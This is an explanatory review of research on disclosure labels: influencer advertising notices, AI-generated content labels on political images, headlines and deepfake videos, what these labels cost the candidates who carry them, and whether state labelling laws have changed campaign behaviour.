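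There are other reasons to be cautious about both increases. The software that identified advertisements was much less accurate than the Twitter version, scoring between 62% and 70% on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfection 100%. It was trained on German posts that influencers had labelled as advertising, and some of those may not have been advertisements. German courts disagreed about how far the law extended, and one lower court held that every post by an influencer who had ever earned money from an account needed a label, until a higher court overturned the ruling. Careful influencers could have labelled unpaid posts to be safe. The software would then have learned to classify some ordinary posts as advertising, so part of each increase might not be real.

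Average likes fell by 483 per post compared with Spain. Ershov and Mitchell describe this as more than half of the earlier average of 769, but Instagram was growing quickly and the average over the whole period was 1,651, so the loss was probably closer to a third. They interpret the fall in likes as a sign that followers were worse off. It could also mean that some followers had been liking posts without recognising them as advertisements.

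According to figures that Ershov and colleagues cite, German influencers still left 40% to 60% of their advertisements unlabelled, compared with more than 90% on Twitter. The threat of fines evidently got many more people to comply, though not most.

Mitchell would let influencers choose whether to join the disclosure system. Those who joined would accept penalties for hiding payments, and the rest would declare that they followed no such standard. Nobody has tried this, but it would be much cheaper to enforce because regulators would need to watch only the people who joined. In politics the declaration would have to be prominent, or few voters would know which group a campaign belonged to.

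### What a disclosure does to its audience

Far more experiments have tested commercial disclosure than AI labels. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers that compared people who saw a disclosure with people who did not. Its results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The table converts them into approximate standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size, to match the scale of the AI-label experiments.

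| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure | Approximate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.255 | +0.53 SD |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | 0.257 | +0.53 SD |
| Resistance to the message | 0.110 | +0.22 SD |
| Credibility | −0.132 | −0.27 SD |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.108 | −0.22 SD |
| Intention to buy or act | −0.023 (not significant) | −0.05 SD |

Disclosure clearly helps people recognise advertising. It makes them like the brand slightly less, but there is no good evidence that it makes them less likely to buy. The effect therefore shrinks at each step from noticing an ad to acting on it, as it did for AI labels, which lowered belief in a post but did not measurably reduce sharing.

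Researchers usually explain these results with persuasion knowledge, an idea the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994. When people realise that somebody is trying to influence them, they interpret the message differently. They see a friend's enthusiasm for a face cream as a sales pitch, for example, and may examine the claims more critically, doubt the speaker or resent the pressure.

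Eisend and colleagues found that recognising a post as advertising mostly made people remember the brand better, and had no significant effect on how much they liked it. Understanding that the post was trying to persuade them made them like the brand less. The effect of a disclosure therefore depends on its wording. Disclosures that mentioned an intention to persuade increased understanding of that intention much more than others did (a correlation of 0.449 against 0.203). Disclosures that used the word "advertising" increased recognition more (0.418 against 0.204).

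People may not realise that an influencer's post is paid for or what its purpose is, but they can usually tell the purpose of a political advertisement. A voter who sees an attack on Kathy Hochul already knows that somebody wants to defeat her, so a notice does less to make the voter aware of the persuasion. These findings are a better guide to hidden political endorsements, where the audience may not realise that a campaign is involved, than to open political advertisements.

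Most of these experiments also made the disclosure more likely to have an effect than it would be in a real feed. In *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, Boerman and Van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies and found that few people noticed disclosures, though those who did usually recognised the attempt to persuade them. In the later meta-analysis, the effect on recognition was almost twice as large in samples that included only people aware of the disclosure.

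Mathur and colleagues tested real influencers' wording on 1,791 people. Telling people that the creator earned a commission made them two to three times as likely to recognise an advertisement on Pinterest, but had no such effect on YouTube. The shorter phrase "Affiliate link" worked only half as well as this explanation, even when the researchers drew people's attention to it.

Many people do not recognize advertising when it is not disclosed. When Ershov and colleagues showed active Twitter users sponsored posts with the labels removed, 34% could not identify the posts as sponsored. The ASA's *Consumer awareness and understanding of influencer marketing summary report*, on research it commissioned in 2025, found that many people were confident they could spot influencer advertising but were often wrong.

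Disclosure can help the advertiser. Ershov and Mitchell cite a field experiment by Sahni and Nair in which restaurant advertisements on a mobile search service got a better response when the service marked them as advertising, perhaps because people took the spending as a sign of a good restaurant. Voters are less likely to take spending on praise as a sign of a good candidate.

### Paid political influencers

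An influencer whom a shoe company pays to praise its shoes must disclose the payment, but federal law generally does not require any notice on the post if a campaign pays the same person to praise a candidate. The FTC's authority covers only commercial speech, and a post supporting a candidate usually sells nothing. The agency mentioned this limit in 2023 when it explained why it could not ban fake followers that people buy out of vanity.

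The Federal Election Commission's rule on online sponsor notices covers only advertisements placed for a fee. The commission considered also covering content "promoted" for a fee, which would have applied to many influencers, but left it out of the final rule. Campaigns must report what they spend, so a payment to an influencer may appear in their public filings. If a campaign pays influencers through an agency, the filing may name only the agency.

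Some states have begun to fill this gap. Since 2024, California has required people to disclose when a political committee pays them to post about a candidate or ballot measure, and the committee must tell them about the requirement. The state's campaign finance regulator can ask a court to order a disclosure, but the law sets no fine for influencers who fail to disclose. The Texas Ethics Commission adopted a disclosure rule for paid political posts in 2024, after press reports that a marketing company had recruited young influencers to defend the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, during his impeachment.

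The gap also affects AI labels. A campaign could pay an influencer to post an AI-made video of an opponent on their own account. Michigan's advertising rule covers only paid advertisements, so whether it applies could depend on whether paying the influencer makes the post a paid advertisement. If the payment is secret, an official would have to discover it before considering whether the video needed an AI label.

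## Does an AI label lower belief in the item that carries it?

In most experiments, people believe an image or headline slightly less when a label says AI made it, and often less still if the label also warns that the item may mislead. The drop is often as large for true items as for false ones. Labels on written arguments have sometimes made the text seem less accurate but have not changed readers' opinions. About half of the people who read a warning that a video is fake still rely on what it shows.

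### Misleading images

The most detailed evidence on images comes from two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, with 7,579 Americans in total. The experiments used AI-made images that had circulated online, including pictures of politicians, celebrities and religious leaders. Journalists or fact-checkers had already found each image to be AI-made and misleading. Participants saw one post and said how likely they were to share it or respond to it. They then did an unrelated task as a distraction before rating how much they believed the post's main claim.

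The first experiment, in October 2023, compared an unlabelled post with posts carrying one of four labels, based on wording that platforms and policymakers already used. "AI-Generated" mentioned only the technology, and "Artificial" said that the content had been edited or digitally altered. "Manipulated" referred to media that was "altered, manipulated, or fabricated", and "False" said that independent fact-checkers had reviewed the post.

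The second experiment, run that December, varied two parts of the label. The first part described the image as AI-generated, described it more vaguely as edited or altered, or was left out. The second part, a warning that the image could mislead people, was either included or left out. One of the six resulting combinations had no label.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | October | −0.14 SD |
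| "False" | October | −0.23 SD |
| "Manipulated" | October | −0.27 SD |
| Altered | December | about −0.17 SD |
| Could mislead | December | about −0.21 SD |
| AI-generated | December | about −0.23 SD |
| Altered and could mislead | December | −0.28 SD |
| AI-generated and could mislead | December | −0.34 SD |

The three approximate figures follow from the average effects that Wittenberg and colleagues report for each part of the label.

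If 100 people who saw no label were lined up from least to most convinced, and their answers followed a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 SD would move the person in the middle to about 44th place, and a drop of 0.34 SD would move them to about 37th. Many people who saw the strongest label were still fairly convinced.

The October results favour harm labels. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.13 SD more than "AI-Generated" did, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.24. The advantage of "False" over "AI-Generated" was smaller and could be chance. In December, however, the plain AI label lowered belief about as much as the warning that the image could mislead. The safest conclusion is that a label with both messages lowers belief more than a label with only one. The combined label's effect was smaller than the 0.44 SD expected if the two effects added up, though the shortfall could also be chance.

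Participants seem to have treated labels about how content was made as evidence of whether it was true. On average, they said every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true or false, including the labels that mentioned only how it was made. In these experiments, inferring that a labeled image was misleading was always correct, because every image was misleading.

The AI label did much less to discourage people from spreading the posts. The drop in willingness to share was hard to distinguish from zero in both October and December (0.07 SD in December), as were the effects on liking, commenting and looking for more information. The other three October labels did reduce sharing, liking and information-seeking, although most labels had weaker effects in December. These are all stated intentions, and real behaviour may differ. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper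 on how platforms label AI content under EU law, cites two newer studies in which engagement fell for labelled content, and notes that this could discourage people from disclosing their use of AI.

### Evidence and arguments

Labels do not seem to weaken written arguments in the same way. Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label did not reduce the effect of a policy message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o model. They deliberately chose issues on which few people have firm views, such as importing prescription drugs or research into cooling the climate artificially, so the messages had a good chance of persuading readers and the label had an effect to reduce. One group saw the AI label, another saw no label, and a third was told that a human policy expert had written the message.

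Most of the human-label group believed the label (89.3%), as did most of the AI-label group, for a combined 92%. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. But the AI-label group moved only 1.04 points less than the human-label group on a 100-point scale (interval: 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). The labels also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

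This is compatible with the drop in belief for images. An AI label removes a viewer's reason to think a camera recorded the event shown, but it is not evidence against the reasons given in an argument.

Gallegos and colleagues' label also described the source as an "expert AI model", which sounds like a recommendation. Campaign notices are unlikely to call the software expert. The word "expert" may have raised some readers' trust in the message while "AI" lowered it, so that the two effects cancelled out.

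The British study of policy news, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, helps separate these explanations because its label contained no praise. People read an article, styled like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For half of them, the article ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale, but left support for the policy almost unchanged.

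The word "expert" may therefore explain why Gallegos and colleagues' readers did not find the labelled message less accurate. It probably does not explain why the label did not change their opinions, since a plain label did not change opinions in Britain either. But universal basic income is much discussed, and some readers may have made up their minds before seeing the article.

Older readers may be an exception. They responded 3.13 points less (interval 0.46 to 5.80) to Gallegos and colleagues' message when they thought AI had written it than when they thought a human had. Comparing an AI label with no label is more relevant to the law, because most disclosure laws would leave human writing unlabelled.

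Many attack ads contain both evidence and argument. Suppose an ad says a senator voted twice to raise his own pay and shows an AI-made picture of him counting banknotes. Labeling the picture would do little to weaken the attack, because the accusation is about his voting record.

### Labels on true items

A label that describes only how an item was made can also make people doubt true claims. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested labels on true and false news in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The true stories came from mainstream outlets and the false ones from fact-checking websites. Each story had a human-written headline and one written by ChatGPT, so the researchers could vary authorship and truth separately.

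In the first experiment, participants rated 16 headlines on a six-point scale, either for accuracy or for how willing they would be to share them. An AI label lowered ratings of AI-written headlines by 0.17 points, with similar drops for true and false headlines. It also lowered ratings of human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled as AI-generated, by between 0.12 and 0.20 points. A "False" label lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.56 points, about three times the drop the AI label caused for AI-written headlines.

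The two labels affected discernment differently. Without labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. The AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of both kinds by about the same amount, so the gap stayed about the same. The "False" label, which requires a fact-check first, appeared only on false headlines and lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.58 points, which would widen the gap to about 1.9 points.

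The second experiment, in March 2024, tested why people distrust AI headlines. Some participants read an explanation of what "AI-generated" meant before they saw any headlines. One version said that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its clarity and style. Another said that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. With either explanation, the label had no significant effect on ratings. When the explanation said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings by 0.08 points, about the same as the 0.10-point drop among participants who read no explanation. People evidently assume that "AI-generated" means AI did everything.

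This is a problem for laws that require the same wording on every use of AI. Michigan's advertising rule applies to content generated "in whole or substantially" with AI, but viewers would probably take the notice to mean that AI generated all of it. A campaign that used AI heavily to illustrate an accurate claim about a hospital closure might therefore lose some credibility. A notice that specified what AI had done, such as "AI-generated illustration", might avoid this, though the headline experiment did not test such a notice on images.

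Labels on images have the same side effect. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people, who rated news posts that paired true and false claims with human-made and AI-made images. Labels lowered belief in false claims with AI-made images, as in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, but also made people more hesitant to believe true claims with such images.

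In one experiment, the label even made false claims more believable. In China in spring 2024, 433 people rated social media posts about food safety and disease that ChatGPT had written. Half of the posts were accurate and half repeated debunked rumours. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice saying that AI had generated them. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale, much as in the other experiments, but raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.71 points. Without the notice, people rated accurate posts about 0.84 points more credible than false ones. With it, the difference disappeared.

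The researchers suggest that some readers took AI to be objective and so trusted confident statements of supposed fact, and that this may be more common in China, where attitudes towards AI are more favourable. The notice raised confidence in the false food posts less among people with a more negative view of AI, which fits that explanation. But the study used only eight posts, nearly all its participants were under 40, and the effect it found on false posts is much larger than the label effects in the British and American experiments. The result would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it, especially for political content. Still, it suggests that the direction of a process label's effect can depend on what the audience thinks of AI, whereas the effect of a label that calls a post false does not.

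### Relying on a video after a warning

The evidence on deepfake video comes mainly from Clark and Lewandowsky. In their first experiment, with the official who admits to taking a bribe, no group saw the fake without a warning, so the experiment could not measure how much the warning helped. The second experiment, in April 2023, used the same scene and included a group that did. Some participants saw a real version in which an actor delivered the lines.

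| What participants saw | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| Version with the incriminating words drowned out | 10.4% (5 of 48) |
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% (32 of 37) |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% (25 of 40) |
| Deepfake, warning that this video was a deepfake | 47.1% (16 of 34) |
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% (35 of 39) |
| Real video, false warning that it was a deepfake | 65.8% (25 of 38) |

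Without a warning, the deepfake raised the share of participants who judged the official guilty by about 76 percentage points compared with the muffled version. With a specific warning, the increase was about 37 points, so the warning removed roughly half of the video's influence. The warning was probably far more effective than a small banner under an image would be, because participants read it before the video and learned what a deepfake was.

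In the third experiment, with the vegan influencer, the fake video led 87.5% of unwarned viewers (49 of 56) and 56.0% of warned viewers (28 of 50) to believe that she had eaten meat. Across the three experiments, 53%, 47% and 56% of warned viewers still relied on the video. The groups were small, so each figure could be well off. In the second experiment, for example, 16 of 34 warned viewers relied on the video, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 64%.

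The general warning made people less likely to judge the official guilty but no more likely to think the video was fake. It apparently made them less sure about video in general, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such warnings. The false warning reduced belief in real footage too, so a politician could benefit from having a genuine recording labeled a deepfake.

A much larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result in two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident that included a local politician's statement about road safety. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman saying she had seen the politician at the wheel. Some of them were first warned that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and was probably false.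 The warning lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who had only read the briefing.

In the second experiment, Spearing and colleagues also used a voice-over to introduce the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeker with old fraud convictions. Participants rated guilt lower when the voice-over discredited her, but even the attack and the warning together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

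Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and they knew about it long before deepfakes from research on corrections to written misinformation. Spearing and colleagues attribute it to people's dislike of leaving gaps in their mental account of an event. In the hit-and-run story, that account includes a road, a victim and a white car, but viewers have no driver until the video names Whittaker. A warning gives them a reason to discard his name but no other driver to put in his place, so some of them keep using it.

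If this is right, a correction should work better when it supplies what happened instead. Viewers who see an AI label on a fabricated confession learn that no camera recorded it, but not why anyone would accuse this person or whether the accusation might be true anyway. A statement that the official was abroad that day, or that the money was a declared loan, would fill that gap. This explanation is plausible, but Spearing and colleagues did not test it, because none of their participants learned who had really been driving.

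Whittaker is also fictional, like Clark and Lewandowsky's official, so some participants may have reasoned that the only suspect in the story was probably guilty. To rule that out, researchers need to use people whom viewers already know.

### Real politicians and attack ads

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that used doctored videos of real politicians. Michael Hameleers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. Some of the Americans watched a video in which the Democrat Nancy Pelosi appeared to sympathise with the people who broke into the Capitol. Some of the Dutch participants watched one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave a speech against immigrants.

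Most viewers doubted the videos, which were very out of character and had small flaws in the picture and sound. Even so, their opinions of Pelosi and Buma fell, most of all among people who had liked them. A fact-check shown right after a video made people believe it even less but did not repair the politician's reputation. The videos did not change viewers' broader political beliefs.

This agrees with the result for the fictional official, whom warned viewers still considered less suitable for public office. It also makes it harder to attribute the continued influence entirely to the artificial stories. But the damage to Pelosi and Buma had largely faded by the end of the week. If the damage fades, a fake would do the least harm if it appeared once, months before an election, and the most in the last few days. Campaigns also show the same ad many times, and American participants who saw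 the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her, though they found the video no more believable.

A candidate attacked by a labelled deepfake therefore cannot count on the label to undo the damage. Some viewers will accept that the event never happened and still think less of the candidate, so the sponsor can meet the legal requirement and keep part of the benefit. This makes a label a weaker deterrent than it looks, unless voters also punish the campaign that ran the ad.

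Fakes that mix real and invented material are especially hard to correct with a short label. A viewer who noticed the label on the Talarico video might wrongly conclude that the candidate's own words were fake, or might believe that both those words and the invented commentary were real. A notice explaining which parts were real would need at least a full sentence, on screen long enough to read.

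### Whether these results still hold

Few of these experiments resemble a political campaign. Hameleers and colleagues made their own fakes from video of real politicians, using voice actors. Wittenberg and colleagues used real images from the internet, some of politicians, but no video. The deepfakes in the other video experiments showed invented people, and the remaining experiments used articles, headlines or still images. None tested a real campaign ad with a notice required by state law.

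Most of the fieldwork is also from 2023 and 2024, when many people knew little about generative AI. In the British study of policy news, 53% of those asked in mid-2024 had heard little or nothing about it, or were not sure. The researchers gave half of the sample a short explanation of generative AI before they read the article. The label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points among people who had read the explanation and roughly 0.24 among those who had not, although the researchers had expected the explanation to make the label more damaging.

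This suggests that part of the AI label's effect came from surprise, which would wear off as people got used to AI. In the headline experiments, the label had no effect when people thought AI had only polished the text, which is now one of AI's most common uses. If voters come to assume that "AI-generated" usually means a tidier background or a synthetic voice-over, the label will also give them less reason to doubt an invented confession. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that labels may become less effective as people see more of them.

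Improvements in the fakes may matter just as much. In Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, 24 of the 30 participants who accepted that a video was fake cited something about the video itself, such as visual defects, and only six cited the warning. As the defects disappear, a warning will have to persuade people without visible flaws to support it. On the other hand, more people will believe an unlabelled fake, so labels will have more false belief to correct.

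The newer experiments do not show that labels have stopped working. Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran their survey after focus groups that ended in February 2025, and respondents still believed false claims less when the accompanying AI images were labelled. Spearing and colleagues' warnings also reduced the influence of a deepfake, but they said outright that the content was probably false.

Changing attitudes to AI are more likely to alter the effect of a process label than of a harm label, because viewers have to infer from the use of AI whether the content is true. That inference could weaken with familiarity, as it seems to have done in Britain, or lead viewers to the wrong conclusion, as it did in China. Michigan's deepfake notice is a denial that the speech or conduct occurred, so its meaning doesn't depend on what people think AI is normally used for.

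## Does an AI label cost the candidate who uses it?

In experiments, viewers think slightly less of a candidate whose ad carries an AI label, at least if they notice the label. This gives campaigns a reason not to make fakes, but also a reason to leave the label off. In states such as Oregon and Michigan, the fine for leaving it off is tiny compared with the cost of a television campaign.

### The New York University experiment

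Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, measured the penalty in 2024 with Shelby Lake, Allison Lazard and Amanda Reid. About 1,000 people saw online ads for invented county commission candidates in real districts. Some candidates appeared to be Republicans, some appeared to be Democrats, and some had no clear party.

Each ad carried either no label or one of two labels that state laws require. The Michigan label, from the state's deepfake rule, said the video had been "manipulated by technical means" and showed speech or conduct that did not occur. The Florida label, which is required for harmless uses of generative AI as well as deceptive ones, said the video was created in whole or in part with generative AI.

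Participants rated candidates who used a label as less appealing and less trustworthy. The effects were "honestly pretty small", Brennen said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), partly because many viewers did not notice the label. The average includes those viewers, so the effect was probably larger among those who noticed. If half the viewers missed the label and were unaffected by it, the effect on the rest would be twice the average. According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, participants were also more likely to say they would flag or report a labelled ad.

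Without a label on an attack ad, participants rated the attacker and the target about equally. With one, their opinion of the target stayed the same but their opinion of the attacker fell significantly, a result the researchers did not expect. The label did not undo the attack, much as a fact-check did not restore Nancy Pelosi's reputation, but in a race between two candidates, the attacker's lower rating still helps the target.

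Participants marked down candidates from their own party and candidates with no party, but not those from the other party. Brennen thinks they already rated the other party's candidates so low that the ratings could not drop much further. He also notes that ads rarely change which candidate people choose, but can affect turnout and donations among a candidate's own supporters. A small penalty among those supporters could therefore matter more than a larger one among opponents.

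The penalty applied to harmless uses of AI as well as deceptive ones. Participants in both parties nevertheless preferred labels on every use, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. They were least supportive of requiring labels only on deceptive uses, the policy most states had chosen. Labelling every use would be simpler to enforce, but it weakens the deterrent against deception, because a campaign that faces a similar penalty for an AI-made background and for an invented confession has no particular reason to avoid the confession.

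Michigan's label did not mention AI, and most viewers who saw it assumed it referred to ordinary video editing. So dislike of AI cannot fully explain any penalty the label caused.

### A label on an ad made without AI

A study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the trade association for people who run campaigns, separated the effect of the label from the effect of the technology more directly. It tested two versions of an ad in which a mayoral candidate promotes himself and criticises his opponent. Both used the same script, but one used no AI and the other used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Some viewers saw each version with the disclaimer "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and others saw it without. All of them recorded their reactions moment by moment.

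Approval "declined sharply" when an ad carried an AI disclaimer, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Viewers trusted the message less even when the ad contained no AI, so they were evidently reacting to the disclaimer itself. They also paid closer attention when it appeared. Trust fell measurably when the disclaimer was in large type, but many viewers missed it in small type. People who knew more about AI were less likely to lose trust.

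The article doesn't give the number of viewers or the size of the drop, so it is hard to compare the penalty with the one in the New York University experiment. The foundation chose the wording it considered the least descriptive that any state required. But Wittenberg and colleagues found that people associate "manipulated" with misleading content, so the disclaimer was partly a harm label. A plain "AI-generated" label might hurt a candidate less. Reactions recorded during an ad also don't show whether viewers still thought less of the candidate a week later.

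The AAPC has an interest in the result because its members make the ads that would carry the labels. AAPC's *Disclosed But Not Understood* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the study, says the research was designed by "the professionals who create and test political messages". On Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect*, the association's director of advocacy used the findings to argue against "reactive regulation". This interest doesn't make the result wrong, and university researchers without it also found a penalty. But only the AAPC's own study supports the claim most useful to the association, that a disclaimer damages even an ad made without AI.

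AAPC's *Meaningful Disclosure Framework*, a voluntary standard, tells members not to distribute an ad, with or without a label, if it presents itself as evidence for something they cannot prove. That rules out inventing an opponent's words, which Louisiana's law permits in a labelled ad. For less serious cases the framework recommends notices such as "Dramatization" or "Re-enactment", which are more informative than "AI-generated". Brennen likewise told NPR (Jackson, 2026) that the law should concentrate on deception, whether the tool was AI, Photoshop or an actor.

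### Do parties pay as well?

Voters who have never heard of a county commission candidate have little to judge except the ad, but their opinions of the parties are already firm and much harder to change. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, told 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents about deceptive uses of AI by candidates of one party or the other. Partisans saw their own side's conduct as a breach of campaign norms, but their ratings of the party did not fall significantly. Independents' ratings didn't either, and further tests ruled out a substantial change in any of the three groups.

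The information did change people's view of AI. In a separate experiment with 1,985 Americans, support for a complete halt to AI development and use was 29% in the control group and 38% among people who had read about deceptive campaigning. Much of the backlash against a campaign's deepfake may therefore fall on the makers and users of AI in general.

These results are compatible with the New York University ones. Jungherr and colleagues' participants read short descriptions and rated whole parties, while Brennen's participants watched ads and rated individual candidates. Someone can decide that a candidate is untrustworthy and still like the party. The difference suggests the penalty will be smaller for a candidate whom voters know well or judge mainly by party.

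Evidence from commercial advertising is mixed. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes research in which disclosing AI use cut click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points, because people took the ads for low-effort work and assumed the product was poor too. But an industry study by the research company MediaScience found that labels did not hurt good ads, according to TV Technology's *Study*. Neither finding is a close guide to politics, where audiences judge a person's honesty as well as an ad.

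### The price of leaving the label off

The penalty matters for compliance because a campaign can avoid it by breaking the law. Let *L* be the label penalty, measured as the money a campaign would have to spend on more advertising to win back the lost support. Leaving the label off carries two risks. One is a fine *F*, which the campaign expects to pay with probability *p*. The other is a loss of support *E* if a journalist or opponent reveals the hidden use of AI, which happens with probability *q*. A campaign that cares only about winning will attach the label if

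*pF* + *qE* > *L*

Oregon's maximum fine is $10,000, so a campaign that thinks it has a 10% chance of paying that faces an expected fine of $1,000. The 164 ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified by September cost just under $80 million, or about $488,000 each. If we ignore any damage from being caught, the sponsor of an average ad would save money by omitting any label that made the ad more than about 0.2% less effective.

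That average is probably well above what a typical ad costs, since a few very expensive ads can raise it. It also covers every state, not just Oregon. For a local ad costing $20,000, leaving off the label would pay off only if the label made the ad at least 5% less effective, so a small campaign might prefer to comply.

Michigan's fines are lower still, at up to $250 for a first offence and up to $1,000 for later ones. State officials told Bridge Michigan they had received one campaign finance complaint about undisclosed AI in an ad since the law took effect in 2024. Even with a 10% chance of punishment, the expected fine for a first offence would be at most $25, and a single complaint suggests the chance is much lower.

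The expected fine would be higher if regulators counted each broadcast as a separate violation, as the FCC did with Sinclair. At the $4,000 base figure in that case, an unlabelled ad shown 500 times would risk a fine of $2 million, and a 10% chance of paying it would make the expected fine $200,000. Other penalties are harder to express in money, such as prison sentences in Louisiana, the removal of winning candidates from office in Brazil, and the loss of public matching funds, which Jay Jacobs wanted imposed on Bruce Blakeman.

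Exposure could also encourage labelling more than a fine does. In thirteen experiments on people such as supervisors, professors and creative workers, *The transparency dilemma* found that those who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who did not, even when disclosure was mandatory. But trust fell further when a third party revealed the use. Martin Reimann, one of the researchers, concludes in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that openness may be the better policy. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as a label does, labelling is worthwhile even without a fine once the probability of exposure is above one half.

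Opponents have good reason to look for undisclosed AI, so that probability may be high in a close race. But many people who see an ad never see the news story that exposes it, and Jungherr and colleagues found no loss of support for a party even when every participant read about the deception. *E* may therefore be smaller in politics than in an office.

Where the law does not set the size of the notice, a campaign can also label the ad in type so small that few viewers see it. It then risks no fine and almost no penalty from viewers. The faint notice on the Talarico video would have had this effect in such a state.

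### Why silence does not look suspicious

According to a well-known economic argument, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out in separate papers in 1981, a disclosure law should hardly be necessary. Suppose that every ad has a score from 0, for wholly invented, to 100, for wholly genuine, and that any campaign can prove its score for free. If no campaign does, voters assume that each ad scores about 50, so campaigns with higher-scoring ads gain by proving their scores. Voters then know that the remaining ads score below 50 and assume an average of 25, so campaigns with ads between 25 and 50 gain by proving their scores too. This continues until only the worst ads lack proof, and voters assume that any ad without proof is mostly invented.

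Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if voters know there is something to prove, proof is reliable and easy to give, and voters assume the worst about anyone who doesn't give it.

Political ads meet none of the three conditions. A viewer who sees a realistic clip has no particular reason to wonder whether the sponsor withheld something. A missing label could mean that the footage is real, that the state has no labelling law, that the AI use was trivial or that the sponsor broke the law. An honest campaign cannot easily prove that its footage is real, because a dishonest one can put "No AI" on a fake. Metadata recording a file's origin, which the AAPC recommends, could help a journalist check, but television viewers would not see it.

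People are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number and could show it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, so those with low numbers tended to hide them. The second players guessed too high when they were shown nothing, so first players earned more by hiding low numbers. A campaign that leaves off a label is relying on voters to make the same mistake.

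### Disclosure as permission

Disclosure can also make the person disclosing behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to guess the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Other students, who had a better look, advised them. Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know how the advisers were paid, and about $24 when they did.

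The guessers discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not by enough. They guessed less accurately and earned less than they would have without it. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or because they felt less obliged to be fair to people who knew about the conflict.

In an AAPC survey cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 20% of Republican campaign consultants thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI without telling the public, but 68% thought it ethical with disclosure. Among Democratic consultants, the figures were 11% and 56%. Disclosure is a good reason to object less to an AI-made ad, but a consultant who has added the label may also feel free to invent something more damaging.

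However, the advisers in the coin experiment could not turn down the payment that gave them a conflict. In a later study, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. Campaigns are more like these advisers, because they can always decide not to use AI. A labelling law might therefore persuade some campaigns to avoid fakes while encouraging the rest to make worse ones.

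### Did the penalty deter campaigns in 2026?

Supporters of labelling can reasonably treat the penalty as a benefit. If a labelled attack harms the attacker, a campaign has a reason not to fake an opponent's words, and it matters less that the label fails to correct viewers' beliefs. This deterrent works only if the campaign expects to have to attach a visible label.

Campaigns in 2026 mostly behaved as if they did not expect an AI label to hurt their candidate. The Wesleyan Media Project's count of AI-made ads kept growing, and most of the ads had no disclaimer. Labelling laws may still have deterred some campaigns, because the tools also improved and there might have been even more ads without the laws.

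Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, used detection software on the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 American candidates from 2023 to 2025. They compared candidates who ran under a state law on AI election content with candidates in the same state before the law and candidates in other states. Overall, the laws had no measurable effect on the amount of AI content. Candidates for federal office used slightly less of it where a law applied, but candidates for state and local office did not.

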